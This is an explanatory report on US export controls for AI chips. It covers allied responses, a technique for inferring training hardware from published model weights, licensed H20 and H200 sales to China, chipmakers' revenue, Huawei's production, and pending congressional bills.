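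Singapore objected more to the suspicion than to the restrictions. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that the government called the country "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their links with Singapore to break other countries' laws. *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said most chips recorded as sales to Singapore never entered the country. According to 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1% of its chips. Wong was more concerned about supplies for local companies and data centres. He offered to help American officials carry out checks and said of the chips in Singapore, "We know exactly how they are deployed". If that means the government knows which data centre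 has them and who rents them, it could help BIS check what operators report, though it would not necessarily reveal what customers train.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would take necessary measures to protect its interests. The Commerce Department said it could restrict imports or put companies on the Entity List if countries tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

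Malaysia has attracted almost $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and most analysts cited by The Straits Times think it has the most to lose. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, nevertheless told data centres to comply. Malaysia also plans to make them disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Officials could compare those figures with sellers' records to look for missing chips, and unusually low power use might indicate that a data centre was running fewer chips than it claimed. Officials would still need the operator's records to find out who was renting the chips.

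## What published model weights reveal about the chips used

Sellers and data-centre operators may know who bought or rented a group of chips, but their records do not show which model the customer trained on them. Developers know which chips they used but often do not publish this information. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds et al., 2026) found no public signs of the training hardware for more than 40% of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

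In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, showed that an outsider can sometimes identify the type of chip used from the published weights alone. He described the method in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, a report from Unemployment Labs, the research group he leads. Six models that four Chinese companies had released since April 2026 contained number patterns matching Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's Hopper generation. Blackwell chips need a licence for export to China, and DePue knew of no reported licence for any of the four companies.

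### Earlier allegations about DeepSeek and Moonshot

American officials and journalists had already accused two of the companies of using Blackwell chips, but had published no technical evidence. In December 2025 The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on several thousand Blackwell chips. Two months later, a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips believed to be in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*. Nvidia declined to comment on that claim, but had earlier called reports of smuggling "far-fetched".

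In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot AI had acquired servers with Blackwell GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. The Information gave a different account of how Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of that account, Moonshot had to link eight-chip Blackwell servers across two Chinese companies' data centres because neither company had enough chips.

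### How the starting values depend on the chip

Before training, a developer's software sets the model's weights to pseudo-random numbers, which look random but come from a fixed formula. A number called the seed determines the sequence. Anyone who runs the same software with the same seed and settings on the same type of chip gets the same numbers in the same places. PyTorch, the most common software for training models on Nvidia chips, uses a formula called Philox.

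PyTorch divides the job of filling the table of weights among many parallel workers, called threads. Each worker produces its own series of numbers and places them at intervals equal to the number of workers. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives a simplified example from DePue. With 48 workers, the first worker fills positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40 workers, it puts the same three numbers in positions 1, 41 and 81.

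| Position in the table | With 48 workers | With 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worker 1, first number | Worker 1, first number |
| 41 | Worker 41, first number | Worker 1, second number |
| 49 | Worker 1, second number | Worker 9, second number |
| 81 | Worker 33, second number | Worker 1, third number |
| 97 | Worker 1, third number | Worker 17, third number |

The first 40 positions are identical in both cases, so an analyst needs values from further along to tell the two arrangements apart.

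On a real chip, the number of workers depends on the number of processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors. For large tables of weights, PyTorch uses 2,048 workers per unit on both Hopper and Blackwell chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using*.

| Chips | Processing units | Parallel workers |
|---|---|---|
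| Hopper: H800, H200 and the SXM version of the H100 | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell: B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell: GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

Training then changes most of the weights, but not all. A language model has a row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. Some tokens never occur in the training text, and training can leave their rows unchanged. Other weights change but keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. *SeedPrints*, a separate paper on tracing a model's origin, also finds that traces of the random starting values persist through training, though it uses them to identify the seed, not the chip.

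DePue worked backwards from the surviving values, trying different seeds and numbers of processing units until he found a combination that reproduced those values in the same positions.

### How DePue tested the method

DePue searched about six trillion combinations, so some wrong ones would match fairly well by luck. Using a statistical model, he estimated that a lucky match would score at most about 8 standard deviations above a typical random result. This is reasonable, because the best of six trillion random attempts should score a little above 7 if the scores follow a normal distribution. The strongest result for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above a typical random result. DePue also checked the combinations against weights he had left out of the search.

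He then ran ordinary PyTorch on actual chips. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. Another 16 were highly correlated with the originals, and training had partly changed the remaining eight. A Hopper H100 did not reproduce the rows.

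DePue got the opposite result with the older DeepSeek-V3. The H100 reproduced all 57,344 starting values that survived in that model, and the B300 did not. DeepSeek had used the same seed for both models, so the seed cannot explain why they matched different chips. Changing the seed by one eliminated the matches. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows that he tested.

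DePue selected the 469 rows because they were useful for the test, so the 95% exact match does not mean 95% of the model was unchanged. But exact matches in hundreds of rows are very hard to explain as coincidence.

He also applied the method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and its results matched their disclosures every time. Even if those models are typical, 24 matches out of 24 are statistically compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%. The tests on actual chips are stronger evidence for the models they covered.

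### The six models

| Developer | Model | Matching Nvidia chips | Tested on an actual Blackwell chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | B200 or B300 | Yes |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | GB200 or GB300 | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | GB200 or GB300 | No |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | B200 or B300 | No |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | GB200 or GB300 | No |

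Not all six of these models were trained from scratch. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so it inherited K3's pattern. A model can also contain two patterns. Mahadik's *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* describes Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code, which is built on weights with a Hopper pattern but has a small part that matches a B200 or B300.

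The result for Kimi K3 fits Kratsios's allegation about GB300s better than it fits The Information's account, because eight-chip Blackwell servers normally contain B200s or B300s. Both could still be right if Moonshot created the starting values on one group of chips and did much of the training on another.

The weights of models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper chips. This doesn't show whether those companies followed the export rules, because DePue's method can't distinguish the restricted H100 from the H800, which Nvidia could once sell in China without a licence. The method is more useful for Blackwell chips because all four in question are restricted.

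### Could the chips have been AMD's?

AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, but an operator can configure it to use fewer. DePue tested an MI300X with 148 or 152 units active and reproduced both Blackwell layouts. The number of workers alone is therefore not enough to rule out AMD.

For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he could use a small difference in how Nvidia and AMD chips do arithmetic. He found 377 surviving values for which the two companies' chips gave different results. Of these, 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's.

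He could not make this distinction for the other five models, but he considers AMD very unlikely because the developer would have had to use the same unusual configuration throughout the cluster that created the weights. That argument is stronger for MiniMax-M3, which has the 148-unit layout, than for the four models with the 152-unit layout, because splitting a 304-unit AMD chip in half would produce 152 units.

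If the developers used AMD chips instead of Nvidia's, they would still have used restricted hardware, because the AMD chips in question are also restricted from export to China, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

### From the starting values to the training run

Creating the starting values takes a tiny fraction of the time that training takes, so a developer could do it on Blackwell chips and then move the weights to other hardware for training. DePue writes that his evidence "supports, without proving" the conclusion that the training also ran on Blackwell chips.

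That conclusion is plausible because a developer would normally create the weights on the cluster it was about to use. But Ríos and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The surviving values cannot confirm this or show how much of the training ran on each type.

Published weights also can't show where the chips were or who owned them. DeepSeek's models would have the same pattern whether the company used smuggled chips in Inner Mongolia or rented ones in Malaysia. Legality depends on those facts, because Chinese companies could apparently rent at least some chips abroad lawfully when DeepSeek made these models.

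In *Chinese AI labs are training models on Nvidia's Blackwell despite export controls*, Claburn took the findings as evidence that the controls are not stopping Chinese developers. Mahadik pointed out that if China's leading developers still depend on Nvidia, the findings also cast doubt on how far China has caught up. Both readings are reasonable. The controls did not keep Blackwell chips from at least one of the four companies, but the weights cannot show how much extra time or money the companies needed to get them.

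### How many chips?

DePue also estimated how many Blackwell chips the developers had used, based on each model's size and the amount of training data. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, his estimate was 1,000 to 1,500 chips running for six to eight weeks, and his wider range was 250 to 4,500 chips. He assumed that the type of chip that created the starting values also did the training, at 35% of its rated speed. The November 2026 threshold for rented computing is about 334 B200s. If the chips were B200s, 250 would be below that threshold and 4,500 would be more than 13 times it.

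Mahadik reports only that the training runs for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of chips for two to three months. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* gives about 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and 12,000 for the five main runs combined. At the $70,000 per chip that DePue assumed, 12,000 chips would cost $840 million, though iXBT says only that the total exceeds $500 million. DePue took the price from a press report about a different cluster, which ByteDance was to use in Malaysia.

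The estimate for K3 implies a training run of about 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming a B200's 16-bit speed and 35% utilisation. The figure would double at 8 bits but stay below 10²⁶. This calculation can't be used to check the size of the run, because it depends on the same assumptions about time, efficiency and data as the estimate. The Vanguard reports that the authors are not confident in the chip counts.

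### Checking the result

Other researchers can check the central claim without DeepSeek's help by downloading the weights, renting a B300 and seeing whether it reproduces the surviving rows. This makes the claim much easier to test than one based on statements from unnamed officials.

By mid-November, few people had publicly tried to repeat the tests. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, DePue said that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had checked the results, but he did not name them. The report also cites a 14 November analysis that found data for five sets of weights in DePue's public code repository, but none for DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. No outside group had fully repeated the tests on actual chips. Kasanmascheff reports that reviewers could get the scripts and test results on request, so some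 of the material may not have been public.

The four developers had not commented in the coverage The Vanguard reviewed. A denial would be more convincing if the developer also explained what caused the pattern or published records of the hardware it used.

### Why the trace may disappear

A model does not need this trace to work. Developers control both the software that creates the starting values and the files they publish, so they could avoid leaving it while still using Blackwell chips. The official who spoke to Reuters in February expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips before releasing its model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still had the pattern when it came out in April. DePue could not recover a pattern from the later DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek may have removed it deliberately, but a change in software or training could have had the same effect.

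Now that the method is public, a missing pattern is not evidence that a developer avoided restricted chips. A Hopper pattern is also less reassuring, because a developer with Blackwell chips could create the starting values on older chips. The most informative result is a Blackwell pattern in a model whose developer had no reason to expect the test, and such cases may become rarer.

The method also works only on models with published weights. Penalties based on it would therefore fall only on developers that publish their weights, and would give them a reason to stop.

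A match can still help investigators because it links a specific developer and model to a type of chip, which sales records rarely do. DePue made that link after the models were finished and without the developers' consent. But he established only what kind of chip probably created the starting values. To find out how large the run was, what data it used or where it took place, investigators would need other evidence, much of which only the developer or its data centre has.

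## Licensed sales to China and the chipmakers' markets

When BIS licenses a sale, it knows from the start which company is getting the chips, what type they are and how many. An investigator of a finished model has to reconstruct those facts. In 2025 and 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to sell China two previously blocked chips, the H20 and the much faster H200. Officials set conditions on who could use the H200s and wanted a share of the money from sales of both chips.

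### The H20 and the 15% share

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to pass the 2023 performance test. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two, as Nvidia explained in a later quarterly report. The 2023 test had not measured either feature. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips it could no longer sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy.

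The government changed its mind within months. In late July officials started reviewing licence applications, and a few Chinese customers received licences in the following weeks, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) on 27 August. Officials said they expected the government to receive 15% or more of the revenue from licensed sales, but they never published a regulation requiring it.

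H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary of the next earnings call. A 15% share of that would have been about $7.5 million.

Large orders failed to arrive partly because the Chinese government discouraged them. After members of Congress proposed compulsory security features for American chips, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator reached a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them products it had degraded to comply with American law. Chinese regulators also banned imports of the H20, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress (IFP).

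### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump decided to allow sales of the H200, with 25% going to the government. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, almost seven times that of the H20. BIS put the decision into a rule on 13 January 2026, replacing its presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

The chips cannot go straight from Taiwan to China. They first go to a laboratory in the United States for testing, and the government charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government collects its share as an import tariff.

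*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the other conditions. An exporter must certify that the sale will not materially delay American orders or take manufacturing capacity away from American users. Total shipments to China may not exceed half the equivalent shipments to users in the United States. Licensees must also identify and document the chips' users, restrict resale and prevent unauthorised remote access.

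### Which conditions anyone could check

Some of these conditions concern events in the United States or Taiwan, where BIS can get records. Others concern events inside Chinese data centres.

| Condition | Evidence before export | Checking it after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| The chip's performance is within the limits | Test by an American laboratory | Rarely necessary, because the chip's rated speed does not change |
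| China gets no more than half the US volume | The seller's shipment records | BIS can use the same records |
| American orders are not delayed | The exporter's certification | American customers can report delays, but would struggle to prove the cause |
| The buyer does not resell the chips | The buyer's promise | An inspector could match serial numbers, if China allowed a visit |
| Only authorised customers use them remotely | A list of expected users | The data centre's operator could check its logs |
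| No military user benefits | The buyer's identity and stated purpose | An inspector would need the operator's customer records and probably its software |

The volume cap is the easiest condition to enforce, but it misses smuggled H200s, which do not appear in the seller's records of shipments to China. The resale condition is harder to enforce because a buyer can move chips after they arrive, and Tang and Tran add that shell companies can hide who benefits. Even an accurate list of users might not identify military work, because Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military development.

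American officials had the same difficulty with computers in China in the 1990s. The new rule requires more information about customers than those earlier sales did, but most of it comes from the buyer through the seller, and both have an interest in the sale.

None of the conditions limits the size of a training run. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s. That would be enough for about 30 clusters of 32,500 chips, each able to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. An approved civilian company that kept the chips for itself could carry out a run of that size without breaking its licence.

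BIS therefore has the most influence over a sale before approving it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official overseeing BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If this is right, staff had less time to review sales while BIS could still refuse them.

After delivery, a company's main incentive to comply is the prospect of buying more chips. Once the sales end, it has much less to lose by ignoring BIS's questions.

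### The sales begin and end

The US government granted licences for small numbers of H200s from February 2026. When Nvidia reported its results for the quarter to April, it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let the chips in. Tang and Tran cite reports that Beijing was approving imports selectively, in some cases only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips under a "70:30" ratio. Chinese officials had reportedly warned companies against buying foreign chips unless they needed them.

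Exports were still minimal in July 2026. Sales then rose quickly, and Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from licensed Hopper products in China for the quarter to 25 October. But when it announced that figure on 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said the company had stopped shipping those products. She gave no reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026). Nvidia had lost its chief executive five days earlier, and BIS had filed its rule on rented computing the day before, but neither event required Nvidia to stop licensed sales.

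Nvidia has not published the number of chips sold. In the Hao Global smuggling case, a buyer paid about $23,000 each for H100s and H200s. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 105,000 chips, enough for three of the clusters described above. This estimate is rough, since the price in China may have differed and the total may include other hardware. But it suggests that licensed sales in Nvidia's best quarter were much smaller than smuggling the year before, which Epoch AI estimated at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s.

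### What Nvidia and AMD lost

Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note to its annual accounts, breaks down revenue by where customers are headquartered. The table combines those figures with those in Nvidia's report for the first half of its 2027 financial year. Nvidia's financial years end in late January.

| Period | Revenue from China and Hong Kong ($ billion) | Total revenue ($ billion) | China's share |
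|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |
| Six months to July 2026 | 12.4 | 177.8 | 7% |

China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell by more than half between January 2024 and January 2026, mainly because sales elsewhere quadrupled. Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers rose by 60% over those two years, although it fell by about a fifth in the second year, after the H20 restriction.

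These figures don't show how many AI chips went to China, because they include uncontrolled products such as gaming chips. Nvidia also warns that the final customer and delivery address may be in a different country from the direct customer's headquarters. For example, a server maker based in China might build machines for a buyer elsewhere. In the quarter to July 2026, Chinese customers accounted for $7.9 billion of revenue even though licensed exports were minimal. The figure for the following quarter is $2.4 billion, about 2% of total revenue, which Nvidia put at $115.8 billion. It covers only licensed data-centre products, so comparing it with the $7.9 billion would wrongly suggest a collapse in sales.

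Nvidia argues that it lost much more than its past sales. In August 2025 Jensen Huang estimated that China could have been a $50 billion market that year if Nvidia had been able to offer "competitive products" there, according to Fortune (2025). He had an interest in a high estimate, but the figure is not absurd, since Chinese companies had spent $25 billion with Nvidia the year before, when they already couldn't buy its best chips.

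AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor in AI chips, also needed a licence to export the MI308, a chip it had designed for China. In April 2025 it warned investors of charges of up to about $800 million, or about 3% of its 2024 revenue. Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge was a similar share of its own revenue. AMD relied more on China overall than Nvidia did, getting 24% of its 2024 revenue there, but much of that came from products other than AI chips.

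### How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei is the leading Chinese supplier of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, wrote in Townhall that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He gave no source. The figure is hard to reconcile with Tang and Tran's account, which implies that Chinese factories were expected to make fewer than 500,000 chips comparable to the H200 in all of 2026. Huawei may have beaten expectations, or the 572,000 may include slower chips.

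Chip counts also don't reflect differences in performance. Institute for Progress researchers found that an H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in late 2025. Even if all 572,000 accelerators were 910Cs, they would match only about 430,000 H200s in processing power. Huawei did not plan to produce a competitor to the H200 until the end of 2027.

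Chinese manufacturers face two main limits. They can make few advanced processors, because the United States and its allies restrict sales of the best chipmaking machines, and they make little high-bandwidth memory. Some of Huawei's recent shipments may have used memory that it stockpiled before the December 2024 export control and cannot easily replace.

IFP estimated that China's output of AI chips would be 1 to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1 to 2% in 2026. Chinese output can grow quickly and still fall as a percentage of American production, which is also growing. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese foundry SMIC to make almost three times as many Ascend processors in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first.

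### Training or inference?

A large Chinese training run on Huawei chips would not appear in records of American chip sales. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI looked for evidence of which chips six Chinese companies use. Their best guess was that these companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the first and usually longest stage of training.

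The job advertisements show companies using both Nvidia and Chinese chips. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up inference with CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, and for another job it preferred candidates who had worked with Ascend or Cambricon chips. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Chinese chips. The model has 16 billion parameters and is probably 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest Chinese models.

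Job advertisements show which skills a company wants, but not how many chips of each type it has or how it divides the work. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, but their conclusion fits other evidence. IFP described Huawei's software as prone to malfunctions in large clusters, and Will DePue found signs of Nvidia chips in the weights of leading Chinese models.

Even if Chinese companies used Huawei's Ascend chips only for inference, those chips would still help them train models. A company that serves its customers from Ascends can move its Nvidia chips to training. It can also use Ascends to produce training data, as it can with Nvidia's H20s. An estimate of China's training capacity based only on Nvidia chips would miss both contributions.

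### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Tiahrt blames the controls for giving Chinese companies a reason to develop alternatives. Nvidia similarly tells investors that being shut out of the Chinese data-centre market helped its competitors attract more customers and developers, which helped them challenge Nvidia worldwide.

However, China began trying to replace foreign chips before the 2022 AI chip controls, so the controls cannot have caused that effort. China set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015 set goals for domestic production. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, four years before the United States restricted the A100. The later "dual circulation" strategy, which Tang and Tran describe, also aimed to reduce reliance on American technology.

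US export controls may have made China's policy of replacing foreign chips with domestic ones more effective. Chinese developers preferred Nvidia's chips and software, and a government plan alone did not make them switch. After 2022 they had to consider that Washington might ban their next order, which made even an inferior domestic chip more attractive. Huawei could then use the revenue from chip sales and its customers' experience to improve its products.

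After the United States licensed sales of the H20 and H200 to China, Beijing restricted imports and tied some of them to purchases of domestic chips. If a lack of American chips had been the main reason for buying Huawei's, the licences should have reduced the pressure to buy domestic ones. Beijing's response suggests that Chinese industrial policy was creating much of the demand for domestic chips by then, though earlier American bans had given Beijing a good argument for that policy.

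IFP argued that Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, so an imported H200 would add to China's computing power without replacing a Huawei chip. If so, the controls could bring Huawei more customers without immediately increasing its production. Over several years, though, higher sales could pay for new factories, which would strengthen Tiahrt's argument.

### Chips beyond the reach of American rules

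The controls on finished chips work through companies that need something from the United States. Nvidia has to obey BIS, and TSMC depends on American tools and customers. A chip that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and a Chinese data centre buys never crosses a border, so no exporter has to apply for a licence and investigators have no customs record to examine. The foreign direct product rule may formally apply if SMIC used American equipment, but BIS has little power over a sale between two Chinese companies, especially when the seller, Huawei, has been on the Entity List since 2019.

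Checks built into American chips would miss these sales too. Congress can require Nvidia to add location reporting to its chips, but it cannot make Huawei do the same. If Tiahrt's figure is right and all of Huawei's chips were 910Cs, Huawei shipped enough processing power in six months for about 13 clusters, each equal to 32,500 H100s, although its software might make clusters of that size harder to run.

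Built-in checks may also encourage buyers to choose chips without them. Beijing cast doubt on the H20 merely because such features had been proposed. Tang and Tran warn that each new monitoring requirement can shorten the time that American companies keep their influence over China's AI industry. A monitoring system that covered Chinese chips would need the Chinese government's agreement and probably Huawei's help.

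### The case for selling

Supporters of sales want Chinese developers to keep using American technology. A company that has written its software for CUDA and trained its staff on Nvidia chips would find it expensive to switch. Continued sales would maintain that dependence and give Washington something to withhold in a crisis. They would also reduce Huawei's revenue and give American officials licence records, which they don't get when Chinese companies buy from Huawei.

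Tiahrt compares chips with satellites. In 1998 Congress, including Tiahrt, voted to place commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies had helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites that contained no American parts. Congress took almost 15 years to reform the rules, by which time the Defense and State departments had concluded that the rules were harming American industry and national security.

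The comparison with satellites is most convincing for customers outside China, who might avoid American chips if the rules become too unpredictable. It is less convincing for China today, because foreign satellite makers could replace the American parts, while Chinese chipmakers still lack the machines and memory to replace Nvidia at scale. Beijing also limits how many American chips its companies buy, so Washington cannot make them as dependent on those chips as it might like. Tang and Tran thought H200 imports might fill the gap until China could make enough chips of its own.

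Supporters also argue that foreign sales pay for American research. This argument is stronger for smaller chipmakers and suppliers than for Nvidia, which is not short of money. In the quarter when it earned $2.4 billion from licensed sales to China, Nvidia had operating expenses of $9.2 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. The loss of Chinese sales did not force it to cut research.

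### The case for withholding

Opponents of sales care most about each country's total computing power. In December 2025, Institute for Progress researchers estimated how H200 exports would change the ratio of US to Chinese gains in AI computing power from chips made in 2026.

| Scenario | US advantage if Blackwells run at 8 bits | US advantage if Blackwells run at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| No exports and no smuggling | 21 times | 49 times |
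| Unlimited H200 exports | 1.3 to 4.0 times | 2.1 to 6.7 times |

The number format matters because Blackwell chips calculate about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while Hopper and Huawei chips cannot calculate at 4 bits. American companies own more Blackwells, so they gain more if developers learn to use the faster format. In IFP's summary, the range for unlimited exports starts at 1.2, slightly lower than in the body of the paper.

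For these estimates, IFP assumed that Chinese companies would spend as much on H200s as they would have spent on a reduced version of the Blackwell, but get only 70% as much computing power for their money. It allowed for up to $15 billion in Chinese government subsidies. In some scenarios, it also assumed that factories would make fewer Blackwells for American customers in order to make H200s for China, since the two chips compete for memory and packaging.

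IFP's comparison overstates the effect of exports because its baseline, the scenario without exports, leaves out smuggling, while the scenarios with H200 sales include some smuggled Blackwells. If smuggling continues at close to the rate Epoch AI estimated, the American advantage without licensed sales would be well below 21 times, and licensed sales would reduce it by less than IFP calculated.

BIS also set a cap that would have limited total sales to about a million H200s, and actual sales seem to have been a small fraction of that. IFP's figures are better read as a warning about what could happen if both governments removed their limits than as an estimate of what the January rule did.

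Its central point holds despite these problems. As long as China cannot make enough chips for its own developers, each imported H200 adds to their computing power. IFP calculated that Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American Blackwell clusters for about 50% more. A rich company could afford that, particularly with a subsidy. The argument will weaken as the H200 ages, and if Chinese production catches up with demand. By November 2026 the H200 was already two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips.

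### GAIN AI, AI OVERWATCH and MATCH

Congress has considered several ways to take some of these decisions away from the administration. The GAIN AI Act would have given American companies the chance to buy advanced chips before sellers could send them to China. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, but negotiators removed it after a lobbying campaign that Nvidia led and the White House backed. Nvidia objected that private companies could have used it to review and overturn the government's licensing decisions.

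The January 2026 rule adopted a milder version of the same idea by requiring exporters to certify that Chinese orders would not delay American ones. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. The bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill intended to achieve that, as the reporter Maggie Eastland recounts.

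Banks's new bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, which might settle some of the doubt about BIS's authority over rentals. President Trump has said he opposes selling Blackwells to China, so the bill would change little at first. But while the ban lasted, the administration could not include those chips in a bargain with Beijing unless Congress changed the law. Tiahrt considers this inflexibility a flaw because Congress took so long to correct its satellite rules.

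The MATCH Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that companies such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan can sell to China. American officials would first negotiate with allied governments and then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier version would have stopped ASML's employees from servicing some machines already in China, but the current one would let them do so with American permission.

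Much of the MATCH Act's cost would fall on companies outside the United States. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, a larger share than Nvidia now gets from Chinese customers. But the Act could limit the supply of chips that Huawei sells in China, unlike licences for Nvidia or tracking devices in its products. Chipmaking machines need parts and maintenance for years, so their makers have reason to keep visiting Chinese factories. An engineer servicing a machine might learn how much it is producing, but could not know which models the finished chips later train.

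The AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts were due to be part of the annual defence bill in early December 2026, along with the Chip Security Act, which would require a way of tracking exported chips.

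## Checking where chips are: the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would give American officials regular evidence of where exported AI chips are after delivery. They now rely mostly on what sellers and buyers tell them, and on occasional visits. Congress had not passed the bill by 4 December 2026.

### How the bill reached the defence package

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored it in the House. The original text, published by Huizenga's office as *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required location verification for every covered chip within 180 days of the bill becoming law. By July 2025, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allowed inspections or certifications by American companies as alternatives to signals from the chip.

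The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act*, a page on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Committee chairman Brian Mast said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that exporting advanced chips required confidence that they "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

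Supporters then tried to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. On 28 June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding it to the House's version. Two days later, the House rejected the terms for debating the defence bill by 224 votes to 198 (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Senate Democrats had blocked debate on 14 July in a dispute over military action involving Iran and the level of spending.

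That dispute had little to do with chips. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported in July that a package of changes to the Senate's version would include the Chip Security, AI OVERWATCH and MATCH Acts. By mid-November it contained all three, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, and the White House had offered comments without endorsing them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive added to the pressure for tighter controls.

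Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, approved them on 3 December. Eastland reported this the next day, citing people familiar with the private negotiations. They said that House and Senate leaders had already agreed, that the three bills had changed little, and that the final text might appear within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill and the president had to sign it before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027, or the new Congress would have to start again.

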